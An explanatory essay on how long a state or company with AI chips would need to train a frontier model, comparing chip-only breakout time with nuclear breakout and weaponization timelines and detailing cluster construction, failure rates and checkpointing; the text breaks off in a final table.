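# What a frontier AI model needs besides chips, and how long it takes

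## The chip arithmetic and what it leaves out

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model writes software, does office work and operates a computer, and it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Only a few companies have built such models, and all of them used very large numbers of specialised chips. Anyone who knows how many chips a company or a state holds can therefore estimate, by simple division, how long those chips would need to produce a frontier model. The result is usually weeks or months, but it is incomplete because a builder needs a good deal besides chips.

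AI chips are data-centre processors specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models. Analysts usually measure their computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked together so that they can work on one job.

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of words. The process takes an enormous number of simple additions and multiplications. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, put the total for OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, at 18 billion billion operations. Each operation is called a FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute.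 A common approximation of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights used in each prediction and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion active weights and 30 trillion tokens of training data would need about 1.8×10^26 FLOP.

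Training happens in stages, the first and usually the largest of which is pretraining, the word prediction just described. Microsoft AI (2026), reporting on its MAI-Thinking-1 model, wrote that pretraining and a follow-up stage weighted towards science, mathematics and code gave the model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but did not specify how it should behave. The model learns this in post-training, which teaches it to reason, follow instructions and act. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. In Microsoft's largest job of this type, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, 4,096 chips only generated attempts while 768 updated the weights. The final training run is the one that produces the model people use, as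 distinct from the experiments before it.

### Dividing compute by speed

The formula is:

training time = compute needed ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is how fast a chip could calculate if it never had to wait. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. The training time given by the division is the chip-only breakout time. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

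Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at 5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 is the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s deliver 100,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.35, or about 3.5×10^19 useful FLOP per second, so a run of that size would take 14.4 million seconds, or 167 days. At 20% utilisation it would take 293 days. With 500,000 chips at 35% utilisation, it would take 33 days.

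GPT-6 Astra has passed Grok 4's record for training compute. Bhatia's figure for it is nearly 10^27 operations, about twice Grok 4's, so every training time in the example roughly doubles.

| Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 100,000 | 167 | 293 |
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 500,000 | 33 | 59 |
| 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra) | 100,000 | 334 | 585 |
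| 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra) | 500,000 | 67 | 117 |
| 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra) | 1,500,000 | 22 | 39 |

These are the sizes of real clusters. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. The 1.5 million in the last row is the estimated capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed in November 2026 as the largest known AI data centre.

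The compute figures are less certain than the chip figures. The big developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from whatever information they have. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* describes several methods, including rearranging the formula above to calculate compute from the hardware and training time. Where those details are missing, Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores. The calculated training times are proportional to the compute estimate, so if GPT-6 Astra took half as much compute as estimated, all its training times would halve.

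Utilisation is the other soft number, and 35% seems about right for a capable team. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, chips about a third as fast as H100s, for 90 to 100 days. Set against Bhatia's figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that implies a utilisation of roughly one third. (The check may be partly circular, if the compute figure itself came from the leaked hardware numbers.)

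Training can also take longer than the 20% column shows. Microsoft got about 20% when it pretrained MAI-Base-1, the model underneath MAI-Thinking-1, on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Lockwood estimates that the run took 510 hours, of which 459 were productive training. Failures, restarts and repeated work accounted for much of the rest. Since the 20% applies to the productive hours, the full run takes about a tenth longer than the formula gives. With the same losses, the 585 days in the table would become 650. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported that pretraining Microsoft's next base model, MAI-Base-2, took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 chips.

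Some of the times in the table are longer than any sensible builder would accept. A builder with a fixed release date can choose when to start training, and starting later means fewer days of computing but better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4 per year, and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months (with a 90% interval of 6 to 14 months). A builder who cannot buy newer chips gains only from better methods, which raises the limit to about 11 months. The 334-day run is at that limit. A builder facing 585 days would do better to spend the first eight months improving its methods and then start training.

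### Warning time

Chip-only breakout time mostly interests people who think about limits on AI. Suppose several governments agree to stop training models above a certain size. They would be unlikely to scrap their chips, because the chips that train models also run them for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between training models and running them for users in 2025. A government that later broke the agreement could switch chips from serving users to training. The other governments would have to notice and respond before the new model was ready, whether by protest, sanctions, sabotage or restarting their own programmes. Chip-only breakout time is a first estimate of how much warning they would have, and an optimistic one if they notice late.

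Chips suit this kind of arithmetic because outsiders can count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts them with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share. Chips are physical objects, a large training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a lot of power, and a few firms dominate the key steps in making them. The paper discusses, among other policies, using public information about computing capacity to estimate what each actor could build, now and in the future. It also warns that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do.

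Plenty of AI chips are outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's share was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which puts the world total between 12 and 17 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is under 1% of that. So on chips alone, many more organisations might be able to build a frontier model than have built one.

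A company may not be able to spare all the chips it owns, however. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100). OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time, and he thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" to tie up half of them for three months, since the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A company under commercial pressure will therefore train more slowly than its chip count suggests. A government that had decided to break an agreement might not care about customers, so its rivals would be wise to count all its chips.

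### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The compute needed depends on the builder's target. The target could be a fixed amount of compute, such as a treaty threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or it could be the frontier at the time the run ends.

A fixed amount of compute takes less time to reach every year. GPT-4 took about three months to train. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size each month. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time it needs for a fixed amount of compute has halved at the same rate. 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation can already reach a treaty threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days.

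The same amount of compute also produces a better model each year. At Epoch AI's figure of a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about two thirds each year, and some developers have moved much faster. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by a small company that builds coding models, describes a base model that matches the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro Base at predicting unseen text with about 50 times less training compute. A limit written in FLOP would have to fall regularly to keep blocking equally capable models.

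Frontier training runs keep growing while a builder tries to match them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. A builder with 100,000 H100s would need 334 days to match GPT-6 Astra's compute, and on that trend the frontier run would by then be 4.4 times larger. With 500,000 chips, the builder would need 67 days, and the frontier run would be 1.3 times larger. Fivefold growth may overstate the recent pace, since OpenAI's training compute grew by a factor of about 48 between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, which is closer to threefold a year. At that rate, the frontier run would be 2.7 times larger by the time the builder with 100,000 chips finished.

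A model can be the best available without using the most training compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but still reached a new state of the art because it focused on scaling up post-training. An outsider who assumes that a rival must match the largest known training run could overestimate how much compute the rival needs, and therefore how much warning time there will be.

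### What has to be there before the division applies

Anyone who calculates a breakout time from chips alone assumes that the builder already has everything else needed to train the model. The chips must be running as a cluster, with power, cooling and a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. The builder needs software that spreads a single job over all the chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Pretraining requires trillions of words of data, and post-training requires problems and ways of grading the answers. The builder also needs a training recipe, which specifies the model's architecture, the data mix, the settings and the order of stages. Developers work out this recipe through experiments that can use more compute than the final run. Finally, the builder needs staff who can do all this and diagnose problems during a run.

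The full interval is the time from deciding to build a frontier model, with chips in hand, to having one that works. How much longer it is than the chip-only breakout time depends on who is building. A company that trained a frontier model last month and then stopped under an agreement still has its cluster, software, data, recipe and staff, so for that company the two times are close. A ministry that has just received its first 100,000 chips may have nothing else. It can do some of the work in parallel, such as collecting data while electricians wire the building. But large experiments need a working cluster, and the final run needs the results of those experiments, so part of the delay must come before the 334 days begin.

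## From enriched uranium to a bomb: the nuclear precedent

Nuclear arms control used breakout times long before anyone applied them to chips, and specialists have argued for years over how much these figures leave out. They say a state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Latency comes in degrees, and David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, compared several cases in *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons* (2022). He runs the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank that has long studied Iran's programme. Japan owns a large stock of plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but has done no concrete work on weapons. Taiwan in the 1980s had not decided to build a bomb, but it ran a secret programme to be ready to build one at short notice if a Chinese invasion seemed imminent. Iran ran a full weapons programme, the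 Amad Plan, halted it in 2003 before finishing a bomb, and kept many of the staff employed on related projects.

### What breakout time counts

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that weapons need. Gas centrifuges raise that share in a process called enrichment. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. Breakout time includes only the time needed to make this weapons material, according to *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress. Turning the material into a working device is a separate step, called weaponization.

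The breakout calculation has the same form as the one for chips. Analysts divide the enrichment work by the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each, and the result depends heavily on the starting material. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that a hidden plant with about 3,100 centrifuges would need at least 496 days to make fuel for five weapons from natural uranium, 153 days from 5% uranium and 15 days from 60% uranium. On those figures, a state that holds 60% uranium has already done 97% of the enrichment work.

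Diplomats knew that breakout time was an incomplete measure, but they used it in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran because it was unclassified and they could calculate it. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that Iran would need at least a year to make the material for one weapon. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and by May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the time at "probably less than one week".

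The estimated time to an actual bomb changed much less. In 2015 US intelligence thought that weaponization would take Iran a year, and that Iran could do it while making the material, so the whole job would take about a year. In April 2022, when the material was only about a week away, a State Department official still gave about a year for weaponization. When two jobs run side by side, the rule is:

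time to a bomb = the longer of (making the material, preparing everything else) + the steps that need the finished material

Cutting the time needed to enrich the uranium from a year to a week does little to shorten the time to a bomb if preparing everything else still takes a year, but it greatly reduces the warning other countries get. Inspectors could watch the known centrifuges, but engineers can do much of the weaponization work on a laboratory scale, which Iran Watch points out is hard to detect. Once enrichment took only a week, Iran could have left this most visible part of the job until near the end.

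### How long Iran would have needed

By early 2025 there was little dispute about how quickly Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In January 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security had estimated about a week, and the US government's estimate was similar. Estimates of the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon varied more, partly because analysts had different weapons in mind. Albright, in *Going for the Bomb*, estimated that a crash programme could produce a crude device in six months or less. Iran could test such a device underground or deliver it by truck or ship, but probably could not put it on a missile. Building a missile warhead and the factories to produce more would take about two years. US intelligence agencies expected Iran to need three to six months to build a bomb, including the time to make the uranium, according to anonymous sources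 cited in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, from May 2026.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, destroying or badly damaging all three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence then raised its estimate of the time Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine months and a year, and Ynet's sources gave the same range. The US estimate had not changed by May 2026, two months into a second war.

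| Who made the estimate | What Iran would have at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025 | Material for one weapon | Under a week |
| US intelligence, before the June 2025 strikes | A bomb, including the material | 3 to 6 months |
| Albright, before the strikes | A crude device | 6 months or less |
| State Department, April 2022 | The weaponization steps only | About a year |
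| Albright, before the strikes | A missile warhead and the means to make more | About 2 years |
| US intelligence, after the June 2025 strikes | A bomb, including the material | 9 months to a year |

Wrecking the enrichment plants therefore added only about six months. One reason is that the uranium probably survived. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. According to Iran Watch's analysis after the June 2025 strikes, Iran could make the fuel for a small arsenal in less than a month if it recovered most of the uranium and some centrifuges and had a secret plant running. If it recovered little or nothing, making the fuel could take several years.

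Outsiders now know less about Iran's position than they did before the bombing. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025, and in November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Stephen wrote that same month in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that there is no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's October 2026 update calls the current weaponization timeline "unclear".

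### The argument over China's first bomb

Hui Zhang, a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center, thought that even the pre-war estimates were far too long. He had studied how China built the bomb it first tested in October 1964. Zhang (2024), in *Lessons from China*, concluded that Iran could go from weapons-grade uranium to a bomb in three to five weeks, and possibly less. In January 2025 he made the case again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article that the Argentine defence university UNDEF reposted as *¿Con qué rapidez podría Irán construir su primera arma nuclear?*

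Zhang wrote that by 1963 China had every component of its first bomb ready except the uranium. The first weapons-grade batch came in January 1964. Turning the uranium into purified metal took one to two weeks, casting it took another two to three, and assembling the bomb took about three days. Zhang saw no reason why Iran should be slower than China had been with 1960s equipment. He judged that Iran's Amad Plan had made substantial progress on almost everything except the uranium, and that Iran had probably gone further since.

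Zhang's figure of three to five weeks is working time. By his dates, the Chinese finished the first uranium core on 1 May 1964 and the final assembly of their two bombs on 20 August, 16 weeks later. He argues, plausibly, that they would have gone faster in a war. Even so, this work came near the end of a programme that had begun in 1955.

Two days after the article, Albright and Burkhard (2025) replied in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on Iran's short timeline*. They objected that Zhang had assumed, without saying so, that Iran had already finished every other component. "No serious student of Iran's nuclear effort asserts that," they wrote. They also argued that China was a poor model because it had extensive Russian help and could work without interruption, while Iran would face the threat of discovery and attack. In their own worst case, Iran would work on weaponization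 in secret for four months before making any weapons-grade uranium. After making the uranium, it would still need at least twice as long as Zhang had said, or roughly six to ten weeks. The total is about six months, which matches their estimate for a crash programme.

The objection about components is stronger than the one about Russian help, because the Soviet Union withdrew its specialists in 1960, four years before the Chinese test. The public evidence also favours Albright and Burkhard on the components. The Congressional Research Service says the IAEA's reports indicate that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design, and adds that Iran may lack experience working with uranium metal. Zhang could cite US intelligence, which said in July 2024 that Iran had done work that "better position[ed]" it to produce a device. But such work falls far short of a full set of finished parts, and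 nobody outside Iran could check the workshops.

Both sides accept that engineers can prepare the other parts before the uranium is ready. They disagree mostly about how much Iran had prepared. If everything else is finished, the time from material to bomb may be three to five weeks. After four months of secret work it may be two months, and for a state that has prepared very little it could be a year or more. Because the time depends on preparation, an outsider estimating it for a particular state needs to know what that state has already done.

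The order of the work also affects how much warning other governments get. Albright describes a version of the crash programme in which Iran leaves its declared uranium alone until two months before the bomb is due. Inspectors would probably notice when the uranium went missing, but if nobody had spotted the earlier work, Western governments would have less than two months to respond. This scenario assumes inspectors are present, but there have been none at the bombed sites since June 2025.

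### Designs and skills

How long the preparation takes depends partly on what the engineers already know. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal, Dennis listed some of what a country needs for a bomb besides enriched uranium or plutonium, including physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, a test site and institutions that can run a large construction project. He then asked how much also depends on skills that nobody has written down.

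The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons, drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains, they distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents, from tacit knowledge, which people have not formulated and perhaps cannot. Someone who has only read the documents usually has to learn the tacit part by doing the work or from people who have done it.

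One of their examples is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. As they told readers of The Independent, its physicists at first thought that producing the plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, told his colleague Edward Teller that joining the new Los Alamos laboratory wasn't worthwhile because designing the bomb was too simple. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Assuming that anyone with enough chips will be able to produce a frontier model is much the same mistake.

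MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and nobody trained successors, the skill would die out, and in an important though qualified sense the world would have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo part of the invention, even if they had the documents. Ritchie (2023) later argued in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that making disarmament hard to reverse would require, among other things, the erosion of tacit knowledge.

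The political scientist Jacques Hymans put more of the blame for slow programmes on management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argued that rulers who interfere in technical work and reward loyalty over competence ruin the professional culture that a bomb project needs. By his count, successful programmes begun before 1970 took about seven years on average and those begun later took about 17, although the later ones could draw on far more published science. If published knowledge were the main constraint, the later programmes should have been faster. But tighter export controls and a greater need for secrecy after 1970 may also have slowed them.

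The best-known evidence on the other side is the Nth Country Experiment, an American test. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California employed three physicists with recent doctorates and no background in weapons from May 1964 to April 1967, and asked them to design a bomb using only unclassified information. A State Department notice published by the National Security Archive reported that the three, working part-time, had "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design" in about three years.

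The experiment shows that secrecy about the design is a weak barrier, but it tested only the design. *Weekly Document 8* (2012), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, replies that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling the device without a fatal accident. MacKenzie and Spinardi can readily accept the result, because three capable physicists can work out what a bomb should look like and still lack the skills to build one. The design alone took the physicists about three years, longer than any estimate for Iran in the table, but they started from published physics, while Iran could start from the Amad Plan.

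Events in Iran have since provided a rough test of the idea of tacit knowledge. When Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of its weapons work, was killed in November 2020, Albright called the loss a setback but thought that the people he had trained could carry on. Israel killed several more senior nuclear scientists in June 2025. By May 2026 Albright was telling reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Some of the six months added to the US estimate may reflect those deaths, but the increase also reflects damage to the plants, and nobody has published a breakdown.

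### What carries over to AI

Chips correspond roughly to centrifuges. Outsiders can count both, and can quickly estimate the time needed by dividing the total work by the rate at which the machines do it. The skills and preparation that decide the rest of the timetable are much harder to see from outside. Two organisations with 100,000 chips each could differ in these as much as Japan and Iran do, yet an agreement that tracked only chips would treat them as equal. Estimates for AI will also depend on the goal, as they did for Iran. Albright estimated that a missile warhead would take four times as long as a crude device. Similarly, a builder that only wants to pass a treaty threshold has an easier job than one that wants the best model in the world.

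It is harder to find an AI equivalent for enriched uranium. A state can enrich uranium to 60%, store it and finish enriching it years later, but nobody can store unused computing time. The closest equivalent to a stockpile is a partly trained model. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a builder could train a model up to the limit, save it and continue training after the agreement broke down. But 10^26 FLOP is only a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. On 100,000 H100s, starting from the saved model would shorten a training run the size of Grok 4's from 167 days to about 134, whereas uranium at 60% has already had 97% of the enrichment work done. A higher limit would leave less training to do after the agreement broke down.

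Chips can also be reused, whereas a nuclear test consumes the bomb's material. Iran's whole stock of 60% enriched uranium would make about ten weapons. When a training run fails, the builder loses time and electricity but keeps the chips, and can repeat the run or restart from a saved copy. Learning by doing is therefore much easier in AI than in weapons work, so a newcomer may be able to close a skill gap faster than one would expect from the nuclear record. But each complete repeat of a Grok 4-sized run on 100,000 H100s would still take another 167 days.

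Weapons engineers can prepare in parallel more easily than AI researchers in one respect, because they can develop most of a bomb without taking centrifuges away from enrichment. AI researchers test their training recipes on the same kind of chips used for the final run, so a builder with one cluster has to split it between experiments and that run, or finish the experiments first.

On the other hand, AI companies can prepare in the open. Taiwan had to keep its weapons staff well practised while denying that it had a weapons programme, and Albright stresses how much it relied on civilian cover stories. Under a limit on model size, an AI company's engineers could keep most of their skills by lawfully training smaller models every week for paying customers. The gradual loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described would be unlikely unless an agreement stopped nearly all large-scale training.

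The finished products also differ, because each bomb needs its own material, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy the file and run it on other suitable chips. Enriched uranium is easier to hide than a training cluster but harder to hide than the trained model's weights. Iran keeps most of its 60% uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), so people could move hundreds of kilograms without large vehicles. A working cluster of 100,000 chips fills buildings and draws enough power to be conspicuous.

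The biggest difference is that the AI frontier moves. Albright thought that even a few crude bombs would probably deter Iran's enemies, although other countries have had far better ones for decades. A crude bomb would still be useful if it arrived six months late. But if frontier training compute grows threefold a year, roughly OpenAI's pace between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, a builder that spends six months preparing will face a target about 1.7 times larger when it starts training. On 100,000 H100s, the 334-day run needed to match GPT-6 Astra's compute would grow to about 580 days, far longer than is worth attempting, so the builder would need more chips as well as more time. The nuclear comparison works better for a fixed treaty threshold, because starting six months late would delay reaching it by only six months.

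## Turning chips into a working cluster

AI chips reach the buyer inside servers, often eight to a server. Besides providing power, cooling and a network, the builder has to test thousands of servers to find the ones that don't work. Large builds have taken from under nine months to a year and a half. After that, the builder has to keep the cluster running. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something breaks about every half hour, and a team that recovers slowly can lose more than half its computing time.

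### From delivery to the first large job

Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis are among the fastest large builds. Construction of the first, Colossus, began in 2024, and it had about 100,000 chips by that September, so the first phase took less than nine months. Colossus 2 is growing faster. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), it had 550,000 chips running in late September 2026, and Musk planned to add 660,000 more in three equal batches by the end of December. Crews can work on several batches at once, so each batch may take longer than the month or two between them. Jin (2026) reported in *В крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* that the main limit on expansion was optical links and network equipment.

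Meta took longer to build two research clusters with about 24,000 A100s in total. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues write in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) that a simple design built from mature parts cut the time needed to "only 1.5 years".

The power supply has to cope with sudden changes as well as a heavy load. When a job pauses, tens of thousands of chips cut their power use at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the models, reports swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre, enough to strain the grid. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips ran slower in the midday heat.

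Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* describes what happens once the servers are in their racks. Imbue, a small American AI company, had 4,088 H100s in 511 servers. About 10% of the servers failed to start, mostly because of physical faults such as unplugged cables and broken power supplies. Many of the others could not run a training job even on their own. Someone had to unplug and refit internal cables in about a quarter of all the servers.

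Imbue's network needed several rounds of repair. The software that manages it could not detect the 320 switches, and the engineers found a mistake in the wiring plan that had produced eight separate networks instead of one. After the rewiring, almost every port reported overheating because gaps in the racks let hot air flow back to the front. Other links failed only under load. The engineers found those through burn-in, which means running new equipment at full load so that weak parts fail before the real job starts. They pushed as much data as they could through every port at once, then disabled the ports that failed or sent them for repair.

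Imbue trained a model with 70 billion weights "in the span of a few months", but does not say how long each step took. It could run jobs on 100 to 200 servers while the network was still unreliable. Other newcomers could also start small experiments before they finish repairs.

Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of servers with the newest hardware break every week, though a few bad machines account for much of this. Imbue recommends having 10% to 20% more servers than a run needs. An owner of 100,000 chips who followed this advice would train on 83,000 to 91,000 of them, and the 167-day run the size of Grok 4's would take 184 to 200 days. Experienced operators may keep fewer spares. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a job at Argonne National Laboratory that uses 512 servers and has 10 spares.

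The first job to use a whole cluster exposes problems that small tests miss. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 B200s where a storage bottleneck appeared with about 60 servers but not with two to four. Five companies had to share their monitoring data to find the cause. Meta caught some problems of this kind before its chips were ready by simulating a 100,000-chip job on ordinary processors (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). In the simulation, the groups of servers took nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available for testing.

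### Why one broken part stops the run

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning all the chips move from step to step together. In each step, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate how the weights should change. They then combine their results and all make the same update. Within a group, each chip usually holds only part of the model and needs results from the others, so if one chip fails, the rest stall waiting for it. Operators usually stop the whole job, replace the faulty server and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training.

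The failure rate of a job is therefore roughly the rate for one server multiplied by the number of servers. Foreman points out that if each server fails once a year, a job on 16,000 servers will fail about 44 times a day. Network links also fail. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour.

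Failure rates per server in six clusters and jobs differ by less than a factor of three:

| Cluster or job | Chips | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures if all the chips work on one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean cluster, 2025 | 504 | 4.9 | 3.2 days |
| Meta research cluster RSC-2 | 8,000 | 2.3 | 10 hours |
| Meta research cluster RSC-1 | 16,000 | 6.5 | 1.8 hours |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
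| Later Meta job | 32,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |
| Meta at its largest scale | 100,000 | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

The operators count failures in slightly different ways, and some of these rates assume eight chips per server. Job size explains most, but not all, of the difference in the last column. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's own 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip job would fail every 50 minutes instead of every 18. A larger network and newer equipment may explain the rest, so a low failure rate may not last as a cluster grows.

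A well-prepared team can keep training productive despite frequent failures. The Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Meta confirmed or suspected hardware faults in about 78% of the other 419. Even so, useful training took up more than 90% of the time, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times because software handled the rest. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that useful training took up 97% of the time in a three-month job on 9,600 chips at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. When ByteDance's software cannot quickly identify a faulty server, it removes a whole group of suspect servers so that thousands of chips do not sit idle during the search.

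Some parts slow down without failing, which is harder to notice than a failure. Every chip waits for the slowest one, and Imbue found that a single server with a wrong network setting could slow an entire job to 30% of its expected speed. In South Korea, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use, and at least two of the three had repeatedly slowed training.

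Restarting the whole job after a failure wastes a lot of time at 100,000 chips. Even after Salpekar and colleagues had worked hard to speed up restarts, one took up to ten minutes at that size. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Connecting the chips to each other is a large part of the delay. Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) found in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* that Nvidia's standard software needed more than four minutes for this at 96,000 chips. Meta's own version set up the main group of connections up to 11 times faster. Even with a customised version, Salpekar and colleagues measured about 200 seconds to start all the connections at 98,000 chips, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000.

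Meta dealt with this by restarting only part of the cluster. It divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with its own full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the other 11 continue, and the group then copies the current weights from one of them. In a test, each failure stalled the whole job for about three minutes. With stalls that short, the cluster would spend 80% of its time on useful work, up from 44%. Meta calculated the 80% from one short test, so a run lasting months might do better or worse.

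The Grok 4-sized run needs 167 days of productive training, which would take 380 days if the cluster trained productively 44% of the time and 209 days at 80%. Knowing how to restart only part of the cluster could therefore save a builder nearly six months. A newcomer without that skill could instead train on fewer chips. Meta lost only 3% to 5% of its time at 32,000 chips, so a run of that size does about as much work as 31,000 chips that never fail. Using all 100,000 chips at 44% would do the work of 44,000, but the smaller run leaves 68,000 chips free for experiments.

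### How often to save

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys, but saving one takes time. If a save takes s minutes, failures come every M minutes on average and the builder saves every T minutes, then:

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work the cluster has to repeat, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

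T = √(2 × s × M)

The share of time lost is then √(2s/M). With a one-minute save and a failure every three hours, the builder should save every 19 minutes and will lose about 10.5% of the time. If failures come every half hour, the best interval falls to just under eight minutes and the loss rises to about 26%.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
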